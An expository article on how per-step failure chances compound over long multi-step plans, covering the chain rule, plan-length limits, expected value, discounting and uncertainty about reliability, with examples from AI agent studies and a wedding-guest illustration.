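# Compounding per-step failure and the value of long multi-step plans

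## How the chances of single steps combine

Many plans have several steps and fail if any one of them fails. The chance that such a plan succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, so it falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance. Reliability engineers use this arithmetic for machines whose parts must all work. Political scientists have used it to ask how any government programme survives the approvals it needs, and AI researchers use it to think about agents, which are programs that take many actions in a row towards a goal.

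A guest travelling to a wedding in another town has to wake on time, catch a bus to the station, board a train, change to a second train at a junction and find a taxi to the church. Each of these is a step, meaning one action or subtask that has to go right for the plan to succeed. The plan is the whole series, and its length, n, is the number of steps, which here is five. A plan with two steps a year apart is therefore short. The completion probability is the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

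The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given success so far. If one in ten guests who reach the junction misses the second train there, the hazard at that step is 10%. How much a failure matters depends on what can still happen afterwards. Missing a bus matters little if another comes in five minutes, but missing the last train that arrives before the ceremony is an absorbing failure, meaning one the plan cannot recover from. The simplest models treat every failure as absorbing, and the arithmetic below does the same up to the point where the guest starts checking departure boards.

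The expected value of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If being at the wedding is worth 100 to the guest and missing it is worth 0, a plan with an 80% completion probability has an expected value of 80.

### The product rule

In this example with invented numbers, the guest has a 0.99 chance of waking on time, 0.95 of catching the bus, 0.98 of boarding the train, 0.90 of making the connection, and 0.97 of finding a taxi. Each chance after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding.

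Probability theory defines the chance of B given A as

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

and multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

So the chance that she wakes and catches the bus is 0.99 × 0.95. Now treat "woke and caught the bus" as a single event, put it in the place of A, and let B be boarding the train. The same rule brings in the third factor. Going on like this to the end of the plan gives

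P(all n steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of that step given success at all the steps before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and for the guest it comes to about 0.80. That is lower than the chance of her weakest step.

The derivation does not require the steps to be independent. Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact for any plan that needs all its steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failed runs by AI agents, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the same rule using hazards, where a step's hazard is its chance of failing given that all earlier steps succeeded. They multiply together one minus the hazard at each step. They caution that each hazard is an average over all the histories that lead to that step, so a particular guest traveling on a day with snow on the line may face a much higher one.

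In practice, people go wrong by multiplying the chance of each step taken alone, when they should use its chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a plan needs ten permits from one office, and the office is either friendly and grants everything or hostile and refuses everything, with even odds. Each permit, taken alone, has a chance of one half, and multiplying ten halves gives about one in a thousand. But the true chance of getting all ten is one half, because an office that grants the first permit must be friendly and will grant the other nine. Dependence can also make joint success less likely than multiplication suggests. Two applications to a fund may each have a fair chance, but if the fund has money for only one of them, the chance that both succeed is zero.

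Political scientists argued for years over a mistake of this kind. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky modelled a US federal programme as a series of approvals and multiplied their probabilities. The result was so low that it seemed paradoxical for any programme to succeed. One critic dropped the assumption that the approvals are independent and got much more hopeful results. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, then tested how sensitive the model's result was to its inputs. He concluded that the supposed proof that success is improbable depended on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probabilities for the single approvals had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how programmes are implemented.

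### Equal steps

If every step has the same conditional chance p of success, the product becomes p to the power n. This is the form people quote, and it is a much stronger claim than the chain rule. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it for language models under two assumptions, meant to aid intuition: accuracy at each step is constant and independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself, so one error fails the task. The formula requires slightly less than this. If the first mistake ends the plan, the chance of success at each step only has to be p when all earlier steps have succeeded.

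This matters when someone substitutes a measured number for p. In measuring step accuracy, Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updates its previous state correctly, even if that state was already wrong. Some models make mistakes more often when their own earlier errors are in their context, so late in a run step accuracy can be lower than p, which is conditional on no earlier errors.

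The table gives completion probabilities for equal steps. They are calculations for illustration, and no measured system stands behind any row.

| Chance per step (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | about 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

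(The two entries in powers of ten are plain probabilities, not percentages. Both are zero for any practical purpose.)

In the table, the completion probability is nearly the same for 10 steps at a 0.90 chance of success per step, 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. Cutting the failure rate per step to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps at the same completion probability. This is because, for a small failure chance ε per step, the probability of completing n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nε) and so depends almost entirely on the product nε. When nε is 1, the completion probability is about 37%.

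People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which subjects could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The single draw has a 0.50 chance of winning and the run of seven has 0.48, yet a significant majority preferred the run of seven. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90% and adjusting down too little. They apply the same explanation to planning, arguing that developing a new product requires a whole series of events to succeed, and that planners who judge the series by the chance of each single event end up too optimistic.

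Intuition tends to overrate a long chain, but multiplication that looks careful can underrate it. The permits example shows one way this happens, and reluctance to assign high probabilities is another. If someone splits a prospect into twenty stages and is too uneasy to give any of them more than 0.95, their overall estimate can't exceed 36%. An overall chance of 90% would require about 0.995 per stage, which looks reckless for any single stage. Forecasters who argue about this online call it the multiple stage fallacy.

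### The longest plan that meets a target

The formula also runs backwards. Suppose the guest, or anybody else, wants a completion probability of at least s. With equal steps the condition is pⁿ ≥ s. Taking logarithms gives n × ln p ≥ ln s. Since p is below one, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≤ ln s / ln p.

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.6931 / 0.01005, or 68.97, so 68 steps keep the chance of completion just above one half and a 69th takes it just below. A stricter target makes the plan much shorter. At the same p, a 90% chance of completion allows 10 steps, and a 99% chance allows only one.

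The benefit of raising p depends on its starting value. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the even-odds task length from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases that length from 34 to 69. Near p = 1, the even-odds length is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate. Sinha and colleagues derive from this that the benefit of a fixed gain in p grows with the inverse square of the failure rate. Their paper's title comes from the same observation. Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% and then to 0.5% doubles the even-odds length each time, though the shrinking gains in p, one point and then half a point, look like slowing progress.

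### What counts as a step

These calculations assume that the plan has been divided into steps, but there is no natural way to divide it. The guest's change of trains can count as one step with a 0.90 chance of success, or as three steps (getting off, finding the platform and boarding), each with a chance of about 0.965 if they are equally risky. The completion probability is the same either way, because the chance of the single step is the product of the chances of the three smaller ones.

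The per-step chance of success, p, and the number of steps, n, are therefore meaningful only as a pair. A plan of ten steps at 0.90 can also be described as a hundred smaller steps at 0.9895, and its chance of success is about one in three either way. Taking p from the first description and n from the second gives 0.90 to the power 100, which wrongly makes the plan look hopeless. For the same reason, "99% reliable per step" is meaningless until its author explains how big the steps are.

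Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids having to choose what counts as a step by measuring a task's length in the time a human would need for it. He assumes a constant hazard of failure for each minute of that time. The chance of completing an hour's work is then the same whether it is treated as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord claims only that the model roughly fits agents' results on one set of tests.

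Even counting the steps an AI agent took can be difficult. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over a simulated company's chat, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent, and those two changes, the new name and the misdirected message, caused the failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, since repeated failures can stretch twenty required operations to eighty. Plan length here means the number of operations required, which is twenty in that example.

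### Scripts and policies

The guest could use a script, which is a list of actions fixed in advance. She would write out her journey the night before, down to the train times, and follow it whatever happens. Or she could use a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. At each point, she would take whichever connection still gets her to the church by two o'clock.

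The chain rule holds for both the script and the policy, but with different numbers. Under the script, the chance of getting past the junction is 0.90. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guest who misses her connection there can find a later train that still arrives in time in 70% of cases. Under the policy, that chance is then 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97, and her completion probability rises from 0.80 to 0.87. A policy's completion probability is the product of the chances of getting past each point that every successful run has to pass, by any means available. Multiplying along a single route when others would also work gives a figure that is too low.

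Current AI agents follow policies. Wang and colleagues describe them as selecting tools, looking at the results and revising what they do next. A calculation that treats an agent's first plan as a fixed script can therefore seriously underrate the agent, depending on how well it recovers from errors. The agent that waited for Alex Turner could also have revised its plan, but it kept waiting.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, not for its own sake. For a guest who works an extra Saturday to pay for her train ticket, earning the money is an instrumental goal.

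Distant acquisition means gathering money, computing power, access or influence over many steps, for use in a much later goal. Its completion probability depends on the steps in both the gathering and the eventual use, so the number of steps, n, can be very large even when each half looks manageable.

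## The expected value of a plan as it grows longer

A plan that usually fails can still be worth attempting if its prize is large enough. In an invented example, a short plan has 10 steps and a prize worth 10, and a long plan has 50 steps and a prize worth 100. If every step has a 0.95 chance of success, the short plan succeeds about 60% of the time and the long plan about 8%. The expected prize is about 6.0 for the short plan and 7.7 for the long one, so an agent that looks only at the expected prize should pick the long plan. This comparison leaves out the time and resources the steps require and any harm that comes from failing.

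### The value formula

An agent that fails at step three never pays for step four, so the cost of a plan depends on how many steps the agent actually takes. It always takes the first. It takes the second only if the first succeeded, which has probability p, and the third only if the first two did, which has probability p². The expected number of steps is therefore

S = 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹.

Multiplying S by p shifts the whole series along by one place, and subtracting the result from S leaves S − pS = 1 − pⁿ. So

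S = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p).

The expected number of steps includes the one that fails, since the agent takes that step too. At p = 0.95, the short plan takes 8.0 steps on average and the long plan 18.5. For a plan of any length, the expected number stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 20 at p = 0.95 and 100 at p = 0.99. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) similarly note that a system that errs on 1% of steps is expected to fail after only 100 steps of a million-step task.

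If each step costs c, and failing costs a further L on top of the steps already paid for, the expected value of attempting the plan is

pⁿV − c(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) − (1 − pⁿ)L,

where V is the prize. An agent that maximises expected value starts the plan only if this exceeds its fallback value, meaning what it gets if it declines.

At p = 0.95, small costs are enough to make the short plan better. The long plan's expected prize is 1.7 higher, but it takes 10.4 more steps on average, so the short plan has the higher expected value if each step costs more than about 0.16. If steps are free, the short plan is still better when the loss on failure is more than about 3.3, because the long plan fails 92% of the time and the short plan 40%.

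The formula assumes that every step uses the same resources, which may be wrong for AI agents. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the resources needed to run a language model through a chain of dependent steps. The total text the model reads grows with the square of the number of steps if it rereads its whole history at every step, but only in proportion to the number of steps if it reads just what the next step needs.

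The formula also assumes that spending stops at the first failure, but an agent can fail and keep going, like the one that waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex Turner. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent set-ups on a single software task, the median failed run read 181,806 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), against 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs lasted about four times as long as successful ones but cost only 1.27 times as much. Harder tasks probably account for some of the gap in the second study, since they make runs both longer and more likely to fail.

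In the extreme case, the agent discovers a failure only at the end, so it carries out every step each time. The long plan then takes 40 more steps than the short one instead of 10.4, and a penalty of about 0.04 per step is enough to cancel its advantage.

### When one more step pays

Suppose an agent can extend a plan of n steps by one more, which raises the prize from Vₙ to Vₙ₊₁. The extra step matters only if the first n have succeeded, and at that point the agent could stop and take Vₙ for certain. Going on costs c, and with probability 1 − p it costs L as well. So extending the plan pays when

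pVₙ₊₁ > Vₙ + c + (1 − p)L.

If steps use no resources, failure carries no extra penalty, and each step succeeds with probability p and multiplies the prize by a factor g, then adding a step raises the plan's expected value only when p × g > 1. In effect, p discounts the prize once per step. The prize has to grow by more than about 5.3% per step at p = 0.95, and by more than about 1% at p = 0.99.

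In the example, the prize grows tenfold over 40 extra steps, or about 5.9% per step, which barely passes the test at p = 0.95. The two plans have the same expected prize at p = 0.944, so an agent that estimates p at 0.95 when it is actually 0.94 will choose the wrong plan.

If the prize grows by a constant factor with each step, there is no best length. Either every added step raises the plan's expected value, even as the chance of success falls towards zero, or none does. By the same arithmetic, a very large prize can justify a plan that almost never succeeds.

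A prize that grows in proportion to length behaves differently, because one more unit is a smaller and smaller addition to what the agent already has at stake. If the prize is n, the expected prize is n × pⁿ. Its logarithm is ln n + n ln p, and setting the slope of that, 1/n + ln p, to zero gives a best length of

n = −1 / ln p.

The best length, n = −1/ln p, is 19.5 steps at p = 0.95 and 99.5 at p = 0.99. Since a plan has a whole number of steps, 19 and 20 steps have the same expected value in the first case, as do 99 and 100 in the second. At n = −1/ln p, the probability of completing the plan is 1/e, or about 37%, for any value of p, so an agent that picks the best length should expect to fail nearly two times in three.

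Mathematicians have studied the same trade-off as the burglar problem, in which a burglar adds to his loot with every job but loses all of it if he is caught. The blog post *burglar problem* (2016) derives that he should retire once his loot reaches (1 − q)/(qλ), where q is his chance of being caught on each job and 1/λ is his average haul. With a 5% chance of capture and an average haul of 1, he should retire once his loot reaches 19. This agrees with the answer for the planner, even though the planner fixes a length in advance and the burglar decides as he goes.

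*Stopping a Sum During a Success Run* (Ferguson, 1976) gives optimal stopping rules for a general version of the problem, in which the gains vary at random and each step has a cost. When the gains are equal and each step costs a fifth of what it adds to the prize, the one-step test gives a best length of 15 steps at p = 0.95, down from 19 without the cost. All of these results assume that a failure wipes out the gains of earlier steps, which is not true of a plan that saves its progress.

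The one-step test can also mislead when the prize comes in lumps. If the 100 arrives only at the fiftieth step, an agent that has finished the short plan gains nothing from an eleventh step alone, so it has to compare whole plans.

### One attempt or many

An agent with a single attempt should compare the expected values of the two plans. An agent that has a limited number of steps and can start again after every success or failure should compare each plan's expected prize divided by its expected number of steps. The figures below assume that neither taking a step nor failing carries a penalty.

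| Plan | Chance per step (p) | Completion probability | Expected prize | Expected steps taken | Prize per step taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, worth 10 | 0.95 | 59.9% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.75 |
| 50 steps, worth 100 | 0.95 | 7.7% | 7.7 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 10 steps, worth 10 | 0.99 | 90.4% | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0.95 |
| 50 steps, worth 100 | 0.99 | 60.5% | 60.5 | 39.5 | 1.53 |

At p = 0.95, the long plan earns more per attempt, but the short plan earns more over many steps because each attempt takes less than half as long. In 1,000 steps, an agent repeating the short plan makes about 125 attempts and collects about 746, while an agent repeating the long plan makes about 54 attempts and collects about 417.

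At p = 0.99, the long plan is better than the short plan both for a single attempt and in prize per step. It becomes better for a single attempt when p rises above 0.944, and in prize per step when p rises above about 0.970. Between those two values, the short plan is better if the agent can repeat it, and the long plan is better otherwise.

An agent can repeat a plan only if failure leaves it free to try again. The burglar can't try again from prison, so he doesn't benefit from a plan's high yield per step. Finishing early also helps only if the agent can use the steps it saves. If it has just one short plan to carry out and nothing else to do, the right comparison is again between single attempts.

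### What a small gain in reliability is worth

Taking logarithms of the completion probability P = pⁿ gives ln P = n ln p, and differentiating gives

dP/P = n × dp/p.

A 1% proportional rise in p raises the completion probability by about n%, because it applies to each of the n factors in the product. This approximation is too low for larger n because the rises compound. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.9595 raises the short plan's completion probability by 10.5% and the long plan's by 64%.

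*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the same kind of multiplication to explain differences in income. It models production as several tasks, any of which a worker can get wrong. In the model, output and wages rise steeply with skill. A careful worker adds most where the other steps are likely to go right, so workers who make few mistakes end up working together.

*Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, an online post, argues that investment in AI is worthwhile even though each further point of accuracy on short tests takes ever larger multiples of computing power, because the economic benefits come mainly from long tasks. On a task of k steps, a given proportional gain in per-step accuracy produces a proportional gain in success about k times as large. The post first described this growth as exponential in the length of the task,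 but a commenter pointed out that success on a task of fixed length grows only as a power of accuracy, and that the length of the longest feasible task grows faster than linearly.

Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people for their time. If an agent's economic value also depends on the length of the tasks it can complete, they argue, short tests understate the return on further investment.

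A small gain in per-step reliability raises the chance of success by a larger proportion on longer plans, but the absolute gain is still tiny when that chance is close to zero. The same rise from 0.95 to 0.9595 adds 6.3 percentage points to the completion probability of a 10-step plan, 7.9 points at 20 steps, 5.0 at 50 and 1.0 at 100. On a 1,000-step plan, it multiplies the chance of success by about 20,000 but leaves it at effectively zero. The absolute gain from a small rise in p peaks at a length of −1/ln p, which is also the best length when the prize grows in proportion to the number of steps.

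The investment argument therefore holds only if long tasks have much larger prizes or p is already high. In the worked example, the rise in p adds about 5.0 to the expected prize of the long plan and 0.6 to that of the short one, because the long plan has the larger prize.

### The cost of a success

People who doubt that long tasks will pay usually start from the failed attempts. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average. Multiplying by the expected steps per attempt gives the expected number of steps per success,

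(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ).

At p = 0.95, a 10-step plan takes an average of about 13 steps per success and a 50-step plan about 240. The longer plan therefore needs about 18 times as many steps per success, though it is only five times as long. A 100-step plan needs about 3,400. At p = 0.99, the averages for the 10-step and 50-step plans are 10.6 and 65, a much smaller increase.

Cheaper steps don't change this pattern, because halving the price of a step halves the cost of a success whatever the plan's length. Halving the failure rate per step from 5% to 2.5% divides the cost of a 50-step success by 2.4 and of a 100-step success by 7.3. Optimists and doubters can agree on these figures but disagree about how much it costs to raise p and whether the payoffs from long tasks would cover it.

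*Efficient Agents* (2025) measures agents by cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. This gives the correct average cost per success only if the user can recognise a success. At p = 0.95, the long plan needs about 13 attempts per success, and somebody has to check each one. Zhao and colleagues include this checking as a separate expense in their model.

A model with a low cost per success can also be unreliable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) estimates costs for eighteen models that each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol was cheapest per successful attempt, at about $0.13. When each model's total cost is divided by the number of tasks it got right all 20 times, GPT-5.4 comes first at $6.80, GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth place to second at $7.45, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls to third. A buyer who can retry cheaply would therefore choose a different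 model from one who needs every run to work.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) provides some evidence on how cost rises with task length in practice. Ord used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and divided the cost of an agent's computation by the hours a person would need for the same work. At their cheapest, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

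The hourly cost rose near the limit of what each agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of one and a half hours, where it failed half the time.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising with task length. He warns that the chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models may be too high. The models are also old now. His figures support the general worry about cost, but they don't test the formula for repeated attempts, because METR gave the models more and more computation on each task rather than restarting failed plans.

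### Maximising value or the chance of success

A planner can also ignore costs and prizes and choose the plan most likely to reach the goal. Researchers in probabilistic planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose actions with uncertain results, call this objective MaxProb. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, express it as an expected reward, where reaching the goal is worth 1 and everything else 0. This corresponds to setting V to 1 and both c and L to 0 in the value formula.

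If the goal is to win any prize at all, MaxProb selects the short plan at both values of p. At p = 0.99, this means choosing an expected value of 9.0 over one of 60.5. If the goal is to win 100, MaxProb selects the long plan because the short one cannot reach that goal. The method compares ways of reaching a fixed goal, so someone has to choose the goal first.

In some situations, the chance of success is clearly the right thing to maximise. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, contrast two cases. A fan with an expensive concert ticket can hire a business jet, which will almost certainly arrive on time, or take a much cheaper airline with a connection she may miss. Missing the concert costs her only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the rational choice. Climbers on Everest, however, may put an infinite price on their own lives. Every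 route carries some risk of death and therefore has an infinite expected cost, so they cannot choose a route by comparing expected costs. Kolobov and colleagues propose that they choose the route with the best chance of success, and use cost only to break ties.

For the concert case, they add a finite penalty for failure. If the penalty applies only at dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached, a traveller with a slim chance of arriving can be worse off than one with no chance, because she may incur the cost of the attempt as well as the penalty. They therefore let the agent give up and take the penalty as soon as the expected cost of continuing reaches that amount.

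Putting probability strictly first also gives odd results. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, compare a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that reaches it with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Under the strict rule, the first is better however large the difference in cost. They propose adding a fixed value for reaching the goal to a bounded value for low cost. If the cost part ranges from 0 to 1 and the goal is worth more than 89, the 0.90 policy still ranks higher regardless of cost. If the goal is worth less, the lower-cost policy can rank higher.

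Among policies with the same chance of success, the one with the lowest expected cost depends on how the planner counts failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two conventions. One counts only the costs of runs that reach the goal, and the other also counts the costs of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes impossible. For the long plan at p = 0.95, the expected cost is 3.8 steps under the first convention and 18.5 under the second. The first convention gives a low expected cost to a plan that usually fails because it leaves out most of the steps the plan takes.

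Steinmetz and colleagues also study a less demanding objective, which is only to determine whether the best achievable chance of success exceeds some threshold. In their example, a security tester checks whether an attacker could break into a server holding customer data with a probability above 0.01. The tester can do this without knowing what the data would be worth to the attacker.

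## Per-step failure as a discount on distant outcomes

Many people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists describe this with a discount factor, a number below one by which they multiply the reward's value once for each period of delay. An agent that doesn't mind waiting can make the same choices if it has some chance of failing at each step.

Suppose an agent survives each step with probability γ (gamma), whatever it does, and gets nothing more once it has failed. If it never failed, some policy would bring it rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on at successive steps. It collects the reward at step t only if it survives t steps, which has probability γᵗ. The expected total is therefore

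γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An impatient agent that never fails but discounts by γ = p per step, where p is the per-step success probability, assigns every policy exactly the same sum as the agent that can fail. The two agents therefore rank all policies in the same order. For a plan with a single prize V after n steps, the sum is γⁿV, which is the expected prize when each step succeeds with probability p. The success probability p thus acts as an effective discount factor, because the risk of failure multiplies an outcome's value by p for each further step needed to reach it.

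Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, says that discounting of this form is appropriate when the agent has a fixed probability of surviving each cycle. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows the equivalence for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The paper multiplies every probability of moving from one state to another by the discount factor γ, which leaves a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. The undiscounted value of every policy then equals its discounted value in a world without that risk.

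Economists had the idea much earlier. Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) weights the benefit of future consumption by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) credits him with the standard explanation of why anyone discounts the future, and illustrates it with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the fruit first, so the bird should discount the meal at the rate at which crows arrive.

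Some discounting can help an agent. Hutter describes an agent that earns l days of holiday by working √l days without a break. With a known, finite lifetime, it works first and then rests until the end. With an infinite lifetime and no discounting, it can always gain by working a little longer first, so it never rests and its total reward is zero. A risk of failure gives it a reason to stop, because each extra day of work lowers its chance of surviving to take the holiday. If it has a 0.99 chance of surviving each day and can take only one holiday, it does best to stop working after 19 days.

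### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that failure leaves nothing. If a failed attempt still leaves something worth F, the expected value of a plan is

F + pⁿ(V − F),

so the discount applies only to what success adds. This can change the choice between the 10-step plan worth 10 and the 50-step plan worth 100. At p = 0.94 the short plan has the higher expected prize, 5.4 against 4.5. If failure leaves 2, the long plan is better, with an expected value of 6.4 against 6.3. A negative F is simply the loss on failure, L.

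The proof also assumes that the risk per step is the same whatever the agent does. With a single discount factor, the shorter of two routes to the same reward always gets the higher value. But a hurried route of 10 steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, succeeds 60% of the time, while a careful route of 30 steps at 0.99 succeeds 74% of the time. Ranking these routes correctly requires a discount that depends on the agent's situation and action. Fedus and colleagues point to work by Pitis (2019) that allows this.

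An agent can sometimes reduce its risk of failure, and in those cases risk and impatience lead to different choices. Suppose one preparatory step, itself with a 0.95 chance of success, raises the chance of success at each of the next 50 steps from 0.95 to 0.96. An agent facing a real risk of failure should take it, because its chance of winning the prize rises from 7.7% to 12.3%. An impatient agent that never fails should skip it, because it would only postpone the prize.

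In *Uncertain Lifetime, Health Investment and Welfare*, Garcia-Sanchez and Pierrard (2023) model people who can influence their own hazard of death by investing in their health, but who don't know how long they will live. In their model, this uncertainty increases investment when the hazard depends on age and decreases it when the hazard depends on frailty. A fixed discount factor would miss both effects because it treats survival as something the person cannot influence.

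### Impatience and clock time

Failure risk grows with the number of steps, while time discounting grows with delay, so they can rank the same plans in opposite orders. Suppose a slow plan has five steps a year apart, a fast plan has 500 steps in one afternoon, and both lead to the same prize. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the slow plan succeeds 95% of the time and the fast plan 0.7%, so an agent with no time preference should choose the slow one. An agent who never fails but discounts by 10% a year values the slow plan at 59% of the prize and the fast plan at nearly all of it.

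Some hazards depend on elapsed time rather than the number of steps. The blackbird faces one of these, because the crows come however few steps it takes. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the opportunity disappears, the slow plan's chance of success falls from 95% to 74%. Ord's hazard per minute of human working time differs from both a per-step hazard and one based on elapsed time, since an agent may get through those minutes much faster than a person.

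If an agent is both impatient and unreliable, the two discounts multiply. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) make the same separation in a model where people doubt that a promised payoff will arrive. The discount for doubt comes on top of pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone agreed that the payoff was guaranteed. Making every step of a plan reliable therefore removes the discount for failure but not any discount for impatience. Theorems about whether optimal agents seek power also depend on the discount factor, so anyone who applies them has to know which kind of discount it represents.

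### Uncertainty about one's own reliability

So far the agent has known its p, but now suppose it knows only that p is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.90, and is the same at every step. For a 50-step plan, the completion probability is 0.605 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, which averages to 0.305. If the agent instead averaged the two values of p before calculating, it would use 0.945 and get a completion probability of only 0.059.

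The mistake can change the agent's decision. If the prize is worth 100 and the fallback is worth 10, the plan is worth attempting because the expected prize is 30.5. The agent that averages first expects only 5.9, so it declines.

Averaging first gives the wrong answer because nearly all the successes come from the case where p is 0.99. If the agent gets through 50 steps, the odds that it is the reliable kind rise from even to more than 100 to 1. Its expected chance of success at the next step therefore rises too, as the last column of this table shows.

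| Steps | Completion probability | Result of averaging p first | Chance at the next step, given success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.7% | 56.8% | 0.965 |
| 20 | 47.0% | 32.3% | 0.978 |
| 50 | 30.5% | 5.9% | 0.989 |
| 100 | 18.3% | 0.3% | 0.990 |

When n is at least two, pⁿ is a convex function of p (its graph bends upwards), so the average of pⁿ is larger than the nth power of the average p. The relative gap grows as plans get longer, so averaging p first undervalues long plans the most. The ten permits from an office that is either friendly or hostile are the extreme case, because p is either 1 or 0.

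All this depends on p being the same throughout the plan. If a fresh coin toss before every step decided whether that step had a 0.99 or a 0.90 chance of success, averaging first would be correct, because the agent could learn nothing about later steps from early successes.

An agent that is unsure of its reliability can also gain by testing itself. Suppose the fallback is worth 20 and the agent can try a harmless 20-step exercise before deciding. If it passes, which happens 47% of the time, its chance of completing the 50-step plan rises to 53%, and it should go ahead. If it fails, that chance falls to 11%, and it should take the fallback. The exercise raises the agent's expected value from 30.5 to 35.4, provided that doing it uses up nothing of value.

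### Hyperbolic discounting

When an agent is unsure of its reliability, its effective discount rate falls with distance. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people and animals, which they call hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. A constant discount factor cannot produce both choices.

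*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) explains the pattern by risk. If the hazard is known and constant, a person who cares only about expected value should discount exponentially, by the same factor for each unit of delay. If the person doesn't know the hazard, the discount rate should fall as the delay grows.

The derivation is short. Write λ (lambda) for the hazard as a continuous rate per step, so that the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), and p = e^(−λ). Let the agent's uncertainty about λ follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers, with density

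f(λ) = λ^(α−1) e^(−λ/θ) / (Γ(α)θ^α).

Here α sets the shape of the curve, θ sets its scale, Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one, and the average hazard is αθ. The chance of surviving t steps is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) replaces 1/θ in the exponent with 1/θ + t. The integral of λ^(α−1) e^(−λ(1/θ + t)) is Γ(α)/(1/θ + t)^α, and dividing by Γ(α)θ^α leaves

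s(t) = 1 / (1 + θt)^α.

When α = 1, this is the standard hyperbolic form, 1/(1 + θt). If α grows while the average hazard stays the same, the uncertainty shrinks and the formula approaches the exponential. With an average hazard of 0.05 and α = 1, the agent has a 29% chance of surviving 50 steps, compared with 8% if it knew its hazard was exactly 0.05.

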